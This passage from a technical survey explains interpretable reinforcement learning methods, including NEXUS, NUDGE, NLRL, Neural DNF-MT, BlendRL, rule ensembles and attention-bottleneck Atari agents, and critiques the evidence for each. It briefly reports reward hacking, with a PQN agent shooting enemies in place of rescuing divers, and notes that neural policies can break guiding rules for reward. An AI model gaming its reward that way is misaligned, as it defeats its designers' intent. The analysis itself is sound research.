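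The agent receives no definition of "get wood" and no reward for completing it. It has to learn what the subtask means from the tasks that include it, because they all share one subpolicy for it. Each task has its own critic, since getting wood is worth different amounts in different tasks. Training starts with short sketches and adds longer ones once the agent does well. Otherwise the agent would almost never reach the reward in tasks with four or five subtasks.

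In a crafting game that Kuo and colleagues later adapted for their Craft domain, the modular agent completed 89% of its tasks, while a single network that received the sketch as an input completed 49%. Given only the sketches of two new tasks, the modular agent completed 77% and the single network 1%. The single network had only a small set of tasks to learn from and overfitted to them. Agents that read the formula as an input later succeeded, but Vaezipoor and colleagues trained theirs on tasks drawn from up to 10³⁹ possibilities.

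Andreas and colleagues infer from the results on new tasks that the subpolicies had learned what their names suggest. Those results are indirect evidence, as is the LTL network's success on new formulas. A sketch is easier to check, though, because only one subpolicy acts at a time, whereas all the modules in the LTL network contribute to every action. A person can watch whether the agent goes to a tree while "get wood" is in control.

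### Rules that choose among neural skills

NEXUS, built by Emunds and colleagues, defines each skill by a reward, so the agent doesn't have to infer what the skill means. In Seaquest, the skills are fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing. Each has its own Q-network and a reward written as a short function of the objects on the screen. All the skills learn from every step, whichever one is in control, so the surfacing skill can learn from what happens during a fight.

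A selector chooses the active skill anew at every step. Emunds and colleagues compare three kinds.

The neural selector is another Q-network, which picks the skill with the highest expected game score. A person can see which skill is active but not why the selector picked it.

The symbolic selector is a fixed list of rules. In Seaquest, the submarine surfaces if its oxygen is low or it has collected all the divers. Otherwise it fights if an enemy is close, goes for a diver if one is available, and fights if neither is true. The list has four conditions, compared with 46 in the rules that NUDGE uses to choose individual moves in the same game. The list is short partly because the neural skills handle the steering and aiming.

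In the mixed selector, rules decide which skills are allowed and a Q-network chooses among them. In Seaquest, fighting is always allowed, rescuing is allowed when a diver is available, and surfacing is allowed when oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. So the submarine can go for a diver despite a nearby enemy if the diver is easier to reach.

This flexibility makes the mixed selector much less readable than it appears from its rules. The agent rescued divers in about 20% of all steps, and in 30% of the steps where the rules allowed it. The rules therefore allowed rescuing in about two thirds of all steps, and because they always allowed fighting too, the opaque Q-network made the choice at least that often.

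Emunds and colleagues compared these agents with PQN, an ordinary Q-learning network, and with BlendRL, the system that GRAIL builds on. Each cell of the table shows the average game score, followed in brackets by the number of divers collected in Seaquest or progress through the level in Kangaroo.

| Agent | Seaquest | Seaquest without enemies | Kangaroo | Kangaroo without threats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
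| PQN | 1,361 (4.8) | 0 (4.0) | 950 (47%) | 339 (41%) |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 (9.2) | 0 (6.7) | 1,889 (71%) | 551 (59%) |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 (12.4) | 9,417 (41.0) | 1,030 (84%) | 449 (52%) |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 (10.8) | 2,483 (15.3) | 909 (86%) | 675 (72%) |
| BlendRL | 2,139 (15.8) | 24,756 (55.6) | 1,956 (102%) | 1,944 (118%) |

PQN shows signs of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the designer intended. It mostly shot enemies in Seaquest and fought monkeys in Kangaroo, instead of rescuing divers or climbing to the joey. The NEXUS agents made more progress towards the goals in the games' manuals. However, their rules and rewards drew on those manuals, while PQN learned only from the score.

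The scores of PQN and of NEXUS with the neural selector both fell to zero when the enemies were removed from Seaquest, although this should make the game easier. Having separate skills was therefore not enough to prevent the failure. The symbolic selector's condition for a nearby enemy is never true in this version, so the agent using it spends more time on divers.

The results in Kangaroo are less impressive. The symbolic agent's progress fell from 84% to 52% in the simplified game, although Emunds and colleagues describe the drops there as small.

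BlendRL collected more divers in Seaquest and got further in Kangaroo than any version of NEXUS, although its Seaquest results varied enormously between runs. Emunds and colleagues attribute its strength to detailed hand-written rules about individual moves, which take more work to write and are harder to read. BlendRL's results also seem to depend on the setup, since it never completed a rescue of six divers in the GRAIL experiments.

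In Crafter, a survival game with mining, crafting and fighting, the NEXUS agents learned all five of their skills, while a PQN agent concentrated on some of them. When the game no longer required drinking, all three versions of NEXUS did at least as well as before.

Emunds and colleagues also tested whether the rewards alone were enough. They trained a single network, using the same symbolic rules to select which skill's reward applied at each step. The network learned some skills but coordinated them badly, and it did much worse than NEXUS in Seaquest and Kangaroo.

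In NEXUS, a person can read the rule that selected a skill (with the symbolic selector) and the reward that the skill learned from, but not how the skill chooses its moves. Reading the reward is useful because a skill's name can be misleading. GPT-4o wrote the first versions of the Atari skills, rewards and rules, and Emunds and colleagues then revised them. In the final version, "fight enemies" earns 1 point whenever the game score rises and loses 1 when the submarine loses a life, so "score points and stay alive" would be a more accurate name. The game score also rises when the submarine delivers divers, which is how the symbolic agent could score 9,417 with no enemies to shoot.

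## Learning a policy as logical rules

In NEXUS, rules pick a skill and neural networks make the individual moves. Rules can also pick the moves directly, as they did in relational reinforcement learning around 2001. That approach relied on non-differentiable steps, so gradient descent couldn't train it end to end. Newer systems turn the logic into arithmetic, so gradient descent can adjust the rules as it would a neural policy. The learned rules look like ordinary logic, except that most have a number attached, which can matter as much as the rule itself.

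### Soft AND and soft OR

Gradient descent can't learn rules written in ordinary logic, because a small change to a parameter either has no effect or flips the answer. Soft logic replaces AND and OR with formulas that also work for truth values between 0 and 1 and match ordinary logic when every value is 0 or 1.

The usual formulas for AND are the product and the minimum. If three conditions each hold to a degree of 0.9, the product is 0.73 and the minimum is 0.9. With the product, training can adjust all three conditions at once, but a long rule gets a low value even when each condition nearly holds. The minimum doesn't penalise length, but training then adjusts only the weakest condition.

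For OR, the natural choice is the maximum. NUDGE uses a smooth version of it:

OR(x₁, …, xₙ) = τ · log(e^(x₁/τ) + … + e^(xₙ/τ))

With τ = 0.1, the values 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.91, and a smaller τ brings the result closer to 0.9. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019) uses a + b − ab instead, which gives 0.97.

The choice affects how a person should read the rules. Suppose three rules recommend the same action and each holds to a degree of 0.5. The smooth maximum gives the action a value of 0.61, close to that of a single rule. Jiang and Luo's formula gives 0.88, so three weak reasons together strongly support the action, and no single rule accounts for the decision.

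A rule-based policy needs OR in two places. A rule about any enemy X holds if it holds for the first enemy or the second, and several rules can recommend the same action.

### Forward reasoning

Forward reasoning starts from the known facts and applies the rules to derive new ones. The soft version keeps a truth value for each possible fact, with the actions starting at 0. At each step, it computes the AND of each rule's conditions, multiplies the result by the rule's weight, and uses OR to combine the product with the conclusion's old value.

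One step is enough if the rules lead straight from observations to actions. A policy with an intermediate idea needs more. Take these two rules for the ten-cell row, both with a weight of 1:

danger(X) ← enemy(X), closeby(agent, X)

jump ← danger(X)

If closeby(agent, enemy1) is 0.9 and OR is the plain maximum, the values change as follows.

| Fact | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
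| enemy(enemy1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| closeby(agent, enemy1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| danger(enemy1) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| jump | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The designer sets the number of steps, which limits how long a chain of rules can be. The steps only derive more facts about the present moment, so they aren't planning. Since every step is simple arithmetic, a reward for jumping can adjust the weights of both rules.

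### From truth values to an action

Now suppose the policy for the row has these two rules, leaving out the one that would take the agent to the door:

1.0: jump ← enemy(X), closeby(agent, X)

0.7: right ← no_key(agent), key(X), right_of(X, agent)

Let closeby count only enemies to the agent's right. In the starting position its value is 0.9, and it is certain that the agent holds no key and that the key is to the right. Jumping then has a value of 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9, going right has 0.7 × 1 × 1 = 0.7, and going left has 0 because no rule recommends it. The softmax turns these values into probabilities of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18.

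The agent needs to jump here, so choosing at random with these probabilities would send it into the enemy 37% of the time. Better rules wouldn't help much, because even with values of 1, 0 and 0, the softmax gives the best of three actions a probability of only 0.58. To make the agent choose the best action more often, the designer can multiply the values by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax, or have the agent always take the action with the highest value.

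With the second option, the agent jumps in the starting position. Most readers would still prefer rules without numbers. Suppose we round every weight and truth value to 0 or 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. Both rules now hold completely, so the policy needs an order for the rules to break the tie. Putting the jump rule first gives the right move.

But suppose the agent starts in cell 1, two cells from the enemy, where closeby is 0.6. The original policy goes right, because 0.7 is more than 0.6, and then jumps from cell 2. The rounded policy jumps immediately. Since there is no enemy in the next cell, the agent stays in cell 1 and keeps jumping forever. Putting the go-right rule first is no better, because the agent then walks into the enemy from cell 2.

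The weight of 0.7 had been acting as a threshold, so the agent jumped only when closeby was above 0.7. Rounding closeby at 0.7 instead of 0.5, with the jump rule first, would preserve the behaviour in both positions. This is easy to see with two rules, but with dozens of interacting weights there may be no threshold that works.

The weights also make the policy harder to edit than it looks. Someone sure of the second rule might raise its weight from 0.7 to 1. The agent would then walk into the enemy from the starting position, even though the jump rule is unchanged.

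### Choosing rules from templates

Jiang and Luo's system, NLRL, was the first to train a reinforcement learning policy with this kind of differentiable rule learner. The designer writes templates that specify how many variables a rule has and whether its conditions can include invented predicates, which the system defines itself. NLRL generates every rule that fits a template and gives each one a weight. The weights of competing rules sum to 1, and training shifts weight towards the useful ones.

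Jiang and Luo tested NLRL on stacking blocks and on crossing a five-by-five grid next to a cliff. In unstacking four blocks, NLRL's return was 0.937 and an ordinary network's was 0.940, the best possible. With seven blocks, NLRL's return was 0.868 and the network's was −0.980. That comparison is a little unfair, since the network's inputs for the last three blocks had always been zero in training. But the network also failed when the top two of the four blocks were swapped, with a return of −0.940 compared with NLRL's 0.936. In a windy version of the cliff task, the network did better than NLRL from new starting positions but much worse on larger grids.

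The learned rules showed a flaw that was not apparent from the scores. In the stacking task, the policy moves loose blocks onto a column that is at least two blocks high. It has no rule for when all the blocks are on the floor, which is how every training episode began. The agent had to move at random until it happened to build a column, but its return was still 0.910 out of a possible 0.940.

Other rules take effort to decode. In the cliff task, the rule for going left requires a number that comes directly after itself, which is impossible, so the rule means "never go left". Two rules for going down, with weights of 0.56 and 0.41, both mean "the agent is at the right-hand edge". Someone who read the weights as degrees of confidence might wrongly think the agent was unsure, because the weight for one condition is split between two rules.

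The stacking policy also uses four invented predicates. Jiang and Luo could explain three of them, such as "the top block of a column at least two high", but they report that the fourth has no meaningful interpretation.

Such predicates exist partly because there are too many possible rules. If an action's rule can use any three of 20 conditions, there are 1,140 possible rules, and with any five of 40 there are 658,008. The rules that Jiang and Luo print all have two conditions, and NLRL builds anything more complicated out of invented predicates. Short rules keep the search manageable, but they move some of the complexity into these invented predicates, which nobody has named.

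### Learning the operators or the layers

Logical Neural Networks, which researchers applied to reinforcement learning in 2021, fix the structure of a formula and learn the parameters of its operators. Their AND has the form

β − w₁(1 − x₁) − w₂(1 − x₂) − …

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. Each condition lowers the result according to how far it is from true. Suppose β = 1 and closeby is 0.9, while the other conditions are fully true. With a weight of 1 on closeby, the AND is 0.9. With a weight of 3 it is 0.7, and with a weight of 0 the network ignores the condition. A reader therefore can't treat the word "and" in the formula as having one fixed meaning.

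*Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) describes how such an agent played text-based games. A pre-trained parser, whose workings were not readable, turned the text into facts, and the logical network used a readable formula to choose actions from those facts.

Differentiable Logic Machines, also from 2021, stack predicates in layers. Each layer forms new predicates by combining ones from the layer below with soft AND and OR, and training selects which to combine. This avoids generating every complete rule in advance. But a rule several layers deep can contain many unnamed intermediate predicates, so a person has to expand it into the original facts to understand it.

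| System | What training adjusts | What people or other programs supply | What stays hard to read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLRL | The weight of every rule that fits a template | Predicates and templates | Invented predicates |
| Logical Neural Networks | The parameters of each AND and OR | The formula's structure, a parser for the facts | The parser and the exact meaning of each operator |
| Differentiable Logic Machines | Which predicates each layer combines | The basic predicates | Predicates in the middle layers |
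| NUDGE | The weights of rules found with a trained network | Predicates and limits on their use | How the weights interact |

### NUDGE

NUDGE reduces the number of candidate rules by using a trained neural policy as a guide. Delfosse and colleagues start with a very general rule for each action, such as "jump if there is an enemy". They create new versions by adding one condition at a time, score each version and keep the best few for the next round. Each version R gets the score

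score(R) = (1/N) · Σ π_net(s) · π_R(s)

where the sum runs over recorded states. π_net(s) lists the network's action probabilities in state s, and π_R(s) lists those of a policy with R as its only rule. The dot product is high when both prefer the same action. N adds up how strongly the rule's conditions hold over all the states, which lowers the scores of rules that apply almost everywhere.

Suppose there are 100 recorded states from a game with one enemy and three actions. In the 20 states where the enemy is close, the network jumps with probability 0.9. In the other 80, it jumps with probability 0.1. The rule "jump if an enemy is close" scores about 1.9, and "jump if there is an enemy" scores about 0.3, so the search ranks the more specific rule higher.

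The formula can overrate rules that rarely apply, though. When a rule's conditions are false, its policy is uniform, and the dot product is still a third. A rule that applies in only one state therefore has a sum of about 33 and an N of 1, so it scores about 33 even if the network would never jump in that state. Such a rule can become a candidate, and the next stage of training then has to lower its weight.

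In that stage, NUDGE gives the candidate rules random weights and trains them with an actor-critic method. The actor consists of rules, but the critic is a neural network, so a reader can't see why training gave one rule more weight than another.

The search helped. With the strictest setting, the agent had 6 rules in 3Fishes, a game about eating small fish and avoiding big ones, and 8 in Loot, where it collects keys and opens chests. When Delfosse and colleagues instead accepted every generated rule, the agents had 30 and 40 rules, respectively, and did worse than a neural policy.

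#### Reading NUDGE's rules

GetOut is much like the ten-cell row: the agent has to take a key to a door while avoiding an enemy. The learned policy has five rules, including these:

0.574: jump ← the agent is close to an enemy

0.562: right ← the agent has the key and is to the left of the door

0.315: left ← the agent doesn't have the key and is to the right of it

NUDGE has a fixed number of slots for rules, and each slot spreads a total weight of 1 over all the candidates. The 0.574 is the first rule's weight in its slot, not the probability that the rule is correct. The remaining 0.426 is on other candidates, which the printed policy leaves out. In the third rule's slot, other candidates have more than two thirds of the weight.

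Delfosse and colleagues also tested the same rules with every weight fixed at 1.0. In Loot, this cut the return from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as random play. Reading the rules without their weights would therefore miss most of what made the policy work.

The rules' labels can be misleading too. Delfosse and colleagues added labels such as "right to eat" and "down to dodge" to make the rules clearer. But in 3Fishes, the rule labelled "up to eat" requires the other fish to be bigger than the agent, which is when the agent should flee.

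To explain a single decision, NUDGE can compute how much each fact affected an action's value. In the ten-cell row, a small increase in closeby raises the value of jumping by the same amount and doesn't change the value of going right. In one GetOut state, this method attributed the agent's rightward move to two facts: the agent had no key, and the key was on its right. Applied to a neural agent in the same state, the method gave the key's horizontal velocity nearly the same importance as its position, although the velocity shouldn't matter.

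#### NUDGE in changed games

Delfosse and colleagues then changed the games without retraining the agents.

| Game | What changed | NUDGE | Neural policy | Random play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3Fishes-C | Colour, not size, decides which fish are safe to eat | 3.26 | −0.37 | −0.64 |
| GetOut+ | A larger world with five enemies | 3.60 | −20.88 | −22.5 |
| Loot-C | The chests have different colours | 5.63 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

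In 3Fishes-C, a person replaced the predicate "is bigger" with "same colour". This gave the agent exact information about what had changed, which the neural policy didn't receive. The result is good evidence that a person can edit the logical policy, but it doesn't show that the rules adapted by themselves. The neural network has no part that anyone could swap in the same way.

GetOut+ and Loot-C are fairer tests of generalisation, because nobody altered either agent. In GetOut+, a rule about any enemy X also covers the four new enemies. NUDGE's results there varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 2.93, but the neural policy was barely better than random play. When both agents trained on a harder version of Loot, their scores were close, at 9.2 and 8.4.

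NUDGE beat a standard Q-learning network on the Atari game Asterix and roughly matched it on Freeway, but it used rules that an expert had supervised. Most of the evidence for rules that NUDGE found on its own comes from small games that Delfosse and colleagues built to require logic.

### Turning a network into a program and back

Neural DNF-MT learns which conditions belong together without templates or a list of candidate rules. The "DNF" stands for disjunctive normal form, which is an OR of several ANDs. Baugh and colleagues build it from two layers, one for the ANDs and one for the ORs. Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and each node computes

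tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + β), where β = δ(max|w| − Σ|w|)

The node is an AND when δ is 1 and an OR when δ is −1. For example, an AND with two weights of 6 has a bias β of 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 12 − 6 = 6, and tanh(6) is almost exactly 1. If one input is false, the sum is −6 and the output is almost exactly −1. With δ = −1, the bias is 6, so one true input is enough to make the output true. A weight of −6 negates its input, and a weight of 0 removes the input from the rule.

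Training rarely produces weights this neat, so the system then removes connections that don't affect the policy and rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6. It removes any connections that have since become unnecessary and translates the rest into rules. If the best policy always takes the same action in a given state, the result is an ordinary logic program. Otherwise, only the AND layer gets rounded weights, and each rule gives a probability for every action.

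A four-cell corridor shows why both forms are useful. The agent starts in cell 0 and must reach cell 3, but "left" and "right" are reversed in cell 1. If the agent can see which cell it is in, the learned program has two lines: go left in cell 1, and otherwise go right.

If the agent can see only the walls next to it, cells 1 and 2 look the same. The program then goes left with probability 0.581 and right with probability 0.419 whenever there is no wall. Rounding this to "go left" would keep the agent from ever reaching the goal, because that action moves it right from cell 1 to cell 2 and then back to cell 1.

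#### What rounding costs

In corridors where the agent could see its cell number, the programs performed exactly as well as the networks. In blackjack, the network won 42.2% of its games and the extracted program won 40.8%. The network's preferred action differed from a textbook strategy in 20% of situations, and the program's differed in 28%.

A policy can have a similar average return after extraction and still fail completely from a few starting positions. In a taxi game, the average return was 7.42 before extraction and 7.60 after it when the agents sampled actions from their probabilities. But when the rounded networks always took the most probable action, they failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting positions.

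Baugh and colleagues traced one conversion failure to a single OR node. Its three conditions had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one state, only the second condition was true, and its weight was too small to make the node true (the sum was about −1.3). Rounding changed all three weights to 6, so the second condition now counted as much as the others. This raised the sum to 6 and made the node true, and the program then recommended two actions at once.

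Conversion also doesn't guarantee a readable program. One blackjack program has 37 rules that define conditions and 201 that give action probabilities, and each of the 201 tests all 37 conditions. The textbook version of the game has only 200 situations where the player has a real decision to make, so a table listing the action for each would be easier to use.

#### Editing the program

The ordinary logic programs can be useful because a person can edit their rules and convert the result back into a network. In one game, the agent opens three doors in a corridor and walks onto a goal. Baugh and colleagues changed the ending so that the agent had to use its "toggle" action on the goal instead. An ordinary network trained on the first version failed on the new one. After a few changes to its rules, the logic program reached the goal in the minimum number of steps, and so did the network they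 made from it, without retraining.

The edited rules are still cryptic, for example "toggle if a_1 and a_12 are true and a_3 is false". Each of these predicates comes from a neural encoder that processes a three-by-three patch of the grid. To edit the rules safely, a person first has to work out what the predicates detect. Baugh and colleagues can describe each one in terms of the grid cells, but the conversion back into a network covers the rules and not the encoder.

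Converting the program back into a network also makes the agent much faster. The network took less than a thousandth of a second to play a game of blackjack, while the probabilistic program took about two seconds. In the taxi game, the program hadn't finished a single episode after 30 minutes.

### Learnable or readable

Graf and Emami describe a general trade-off in soft logic, in which more learnable relaxations are less interpretable. NLRL illustrates why. Suppose its rules give the three actions truth values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0. If the system divided each value by the total, the first action would have a probability of 0.67. The agent could act fairly decisively even when every truth value was near zero, because only the ratios would matter. Jiang and Luo found that this normalization led to what they call tricky policies.

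NLRL therefore uses a different formula. When the values sum to less than 1, it spreads the missing probability evenly over the actions, so the same three values give 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32. To act decisively, the agent has to raise the right rules' weights close to 1, which also makes the rules easier to read.

Neural DNF-MT raises δ gradually from 0.1 to its full strength during training, because the model may learn no rules at all if it has to behave like strict logic from the start. Extra penalties push the outputs towards 1 or −1. Baugh and colleagues report that these penalties make the later conversion easier but good solutions less likely. In the door game, 6 of 32 runs never learned to finish, and 25 of the other 26 converted into working programs.

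The size of the trade-off depends on the task. Rounding loses nothing when a short list of crisp rules can solve the task, as in the corridors with cell numbers. It loses more when the policy depends on a balance between many weak conditions, and a readable version would then have to include the weights.

### Mixing rules with an opaque policy

Some moves are hard to put into rules at all, such as the exact position from which to punch a monkey in Kangaroo. BlendRL, by Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, keeps a neural policy for these and mixes it with a rule-based one:

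π(a|s) = β · π_neural(a|s) + (1 − β) · π_logic(a|s)

The weight β changes from state to state, and in the version that performed best, rules determine it too. In Kangaroo, being close to a monkey or a falling coconut favours the neural policy, and having nothing nearby favours the logical one. GPT-4o wrote the rules, the predicates and the functions that evaluate them. BlendRL trains the rules' weights and the neural policy together but doesn't discover new rules.

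The table compares scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the human reference. DQN and PPO are standard neural methods.

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlendRL | 474.4 | 94.7 | 48.4 |
| SCoBots | 149.7 | 52.2 | 5.8 |
| NUDGE | 112.1 | −3.6 | 1.7 |
| DQN | 98.4 | 61.3 | 3.5 |
| PPO | 26.1 | 14.8 | 28.4 |

NUDGE performs poorly in two of the three games, which supports Shindo and colleagues' view that rules alone are ill-suited to quick reactions. It is less clear how much of BlendRL's lead comes from mixing the two policies, because BlendRL also had rules from a language model and a list of objects in addition to the pixels.

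Mixing in a neural policy makes the rules a much weaker guide to what the agent will do. In the ten-cell row, suppose the logical policy gives jumping, going right and going left probabilities of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, while a neural policy gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, the mixture gives about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.14, so the agent will most likely go right even though the jump rule is the strongest in this state.

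The rules for β also switch control to the neural policy when an enemy is near. This is sensible for playing well, but it makes the logical policy least informative in the states that matter most to someone checking how the agent handles danger.

### Adding rules together

An additive rule ensemble combines rules by addition instead of with AND and OR. Each rule tests a few thresholds, such as "the enemy is at most one cell ahead", and adds a number to the total if the test succeeds. *Orthogonal Gradient Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*, which is about learning small sets of such rules, explains that a person can read one rule at a time and work out its contribution mentally, and that the rules can still capture interactions between several inputs.

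*Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang and colleagues) first used rule ensembles in place of a network that estimates action values. *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses them as the actor and keeps a neural network as the critic. Each action has its own ensemble, whose total estimates the action's advantage, and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

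In the ten-cell row, one rule could add 0.5 to the score for jumping when an enemy is one cell ahead, and another could subtract 0.6 from the score for going right. NUDGE's rules can only count in favor of an action, not directly against it. An action's total score here can also exceed 1, so the softmax can give the top-scoring action as high a probability as the task requires.

During training, the system repeatedly deletes the rules with the smallest weights, searches for new ones that add information the others lack, and recalculates all the weights. Unlike NUDGE, it doesn't need a trained network to suggest rules.

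Yang and colleagues report that their method matches or exceeds representative reinforcement learning models in seven environments. More detailed figures come from papernotes' *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, a machine-written summary of the paper that may contain errors. According to the summary, the rule-based actor had the best results in a simple driving task and in two simulations of heating and cooling a building. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, it scored 499 out of 500. But in a task called Postman it scored 27.1, well below the best neural method's 34.7, which doesn't fit Yang and colleagues' claim.

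According to papernotes, 12 rules per action worked best in CartPole, or 24 rules for its two actions. Adding more rules worsened the results and made the policy harder to read. A person can check each rule quickly, but to predict a move, they have to add up all the rules that apply.

These rules compare numbers, such as a position or a speed, with thresholds. They contain no variables, so a rule about the first enemy doesn't automatically apply to a second one. That may not matter for a building with a fixed set of sensors, but in GetOut+ the ensemble would need new inputs and rules for the extra enemies.

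### Logic that only guides training

Many systems that combine logic with reinforcement learning don't produce a readable policy. For example, building controls often follow rules such as "if the temperature is above 24°C, turn on the air conditioner", and a designer can train a neural policy with a penalty for departing from them. This may make training faster and more stable, but the finished policy is still an ordinary neural network, which can break the rules when it has learned that doing so increases its reward.

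Extra rewards based on a logical formula have the same limitation. They change what the network learns, and a person can read the formula to see what the designer wanted, but not how the network chooses an action.

NUDGE uses an opaque network to find rules, which then choose the actions without the network. In the opposite kind of system, rules only guide the training. Deleting a rule after training shows the difference, because an agent will keep making exactly the same decisions if the rule only guided its training.

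## Forcing a policy through an attention bottleneck

An attention bottleneck limits what the finished network can use, unlike logic that only guides training. The policy receives only what a few attention operations select from the observation, so a person can draw the selection on top of the image and see roughly which parts the decision could have used. The bottleneck doesn't make it any easier to understand what the policy then does with the selected information.

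Unlike the attention in Box-World, which keeps every part of the image, a bottleneck discards most of it. Soft attention gives each location a weight and passes on a weighted sum, so gradient descent can train it directly. Hard attention keeps some locations and discards the rest, which gives a cleaner attention map but is harder to train. The designer also has to decide where to put the bottleneck, which affects how far a person can trust the map. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes attention over features the network has already computed from attention over patches of the raw image.

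### Queries from memory

The best-known soft bottleneck is the one that Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built for Atari games. Its agent goes through five steps each time it chooses an action:

1. A small convolutional network with a recurrent layer on top turns the screen into a grid of 27 × 20 = 540 locations. Each location gets a key vector of 8 numbers and a value vector of 120.
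2. The agent appends a fixed code of 64 numbers to both vectors, which identifies the location's position on the screen.
3. A second recurrent network, which also chooses the actions, produces four queries from its state after the previous time step.
4. The dot product of a query with each key vector gives 540 scores, and a softmax turns them into attention weights.
5. The agent multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them all up. The result is one "answer" of 184 numbers per query.

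The action-choosing network then receives the four answers, along with the queries, its last action and its last reward. The answers contain 736 numbers in total, compared with 64,800 in the value vectors before the agent added the position codes. Mott and colleagues call this attention top-down, because the queries depend on the agent's memory rather than directly on the current screen.

The sum in the last step removes the spatial layout. If two locations swapped their vectors and weights, the answer would be the same, so the agent could tell that there is an enemy but not where it is. The position codes solve this problem. They are wave patterns such as cos(πui/h) · cos(πvj/w), where i and j are the row and column, h and w are the height and width of the grid, and u and v set the frequencies.

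In the ten-cell row, suppose one query gives a score of 4 to the enemy's cell, 3 to the cell with the key and 0 to the other eight. The softmax gives the enemy's cell a weight of 0.66, the key's cell 0.24, and each of the others 0.012. The map would show one bright cell, one dimmer cell and eight that look black, although those eight together contribute almost a tenth of the answer.

If the position code in this example were just the cell number, blending would give the answer a position of 4.0, the weighted average of all ten numbers, even though cell 4 is empty. Waves at several frequencies preserve more information than a single average, and the agent can use separate queries for separate objects, but a query that covers two things at once always returns a mixture.

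### "What" and "where"

Each query has one part that it compares with the content of a location and another that it compares with the position code:

score = (content part · key vector) + (position part · position code)

If the position part is zero, the query finds a kind of object wherever it is, and the agent can read the object's position from the answer. If the content part is zero, the query inspects a fixed place, and the agent can read what is there. A query can also combine the two, for example to find enemies in the top left corner.

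Splitting the score gives a reader information that the map leaves out. In the starting position of the row, a query for enemies and a query for cell 3 could produce the same map. If the enemy moved to cell 7, only the enemy query's bright spot would move with it.

Mott and colleagues therefore coloured each location according to which part contributed more. In the racing game Enduro, one query scanned the horizon using both parts, then relied mostly on content once it was tracking a car. Another attended mostly to the area just in front of the player's car. They call such a spot a trip wire. In Space Invaders, two trip wires flank the player's ship, and the ship moves away as soon as a bullet crosses one. A trip wire is bright even when nothing is there, so it can show that the agent is relying on the absence of a bullet.

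These descriptions come from watching videos of the agent. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that when researchers use such maps to make claims like these, the claims are often unfalsifiable.

### Scores on Atari

Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of 57 games and compared each one with two networks that had no bottleneck. Scores are scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human reference score.

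| | Feedforward network | Network with memory | Attention agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median of all games | 284.5% | 45.0% | 407.1% |
| Mean of all games | 1,479.5% | 1,222.0% | 1,649.0% |
| Amidar | 50.9% | 2.7% | 1,138.9% |
| Seaquest | 8.5% | 0.6% | 546.5% |
| Kangaroo | 178.9% | 174.1% | 0.6% |
| Chopper Command | 5,885.2% | 8,622.1% | 12.3% |
| Battle Zone | 151.9% | 216.2% | 2.1% |
| Tennis | 307.4% | 153.5% | 0.7% |

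So the bottleneck didn't lower the typical score, but in some games the agent hardly learned to play. Battle Zone was one of them, which is surprising because Mott and colleagues used it, along with five other games, to choose the agent's training settings.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the bottleneck because the networks differ in other ways. The attention agent processes the screen with a shallower convolutional network than the two baselines do, and its network has a recurrent layer. The feedforward baseline has no memory. The other baseline has memory, but it scored close to zero in many games that the feedforward one played well, such as Ms. Pac-Man (6.4% against 195.9%). These scores suggest that its training failed, so it probably isn't a fair test of memory.

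A second experiment changed only the queries. One variant of the agent learned fixed queries that didn't depend on its memory. Another had no queries and weighted each location by the length of its key vector. Over seven games, the original agent had a median score of 541.1%, and the two variants had medians of about 275%. Mott and colleagues report large drops in six of the seven games, but their figures show a tie in Enduro, so the original agent scored clearly higher in only five.

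In Seaquest the fixed queries won, 1,435.9% to 28.2%. Mott and colleagues suggest that the enemies follow such a regular pattern that the agent has little need for sequential decisions. The design that scored 28.2% here scored 546.5% in the main experiment, so the result for any single game is weak evidence.

### Does the agent use what it attends to?

In one of three checks, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the Seaquest image at a time and place where fish never appear. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish was not part of the game's state, so the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent was reacting to the image rather than replaying a memorised sequence, though they describe only one such episode.

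For the second check, they set every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. In the ten-cell example, the cut-off would be 0.066, so the eight dark cells would be set to zero, leaving weights of 0.73 on the enemy's cell and 0.27 on the key's. If the agent had been collecting useful information from the dark areas, its score should fall.

| Game | Score with small weights removed, as a share of the normal score |
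| --- | --- |
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

Mott and colleagues conclude that performance doesn't degrade. The results are compatible with that, but with only 15 runs per setting they are also compatible with a loss of 10% or more in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. Even if the average score stayed the same, a few decisions could have depended on the dark areas.

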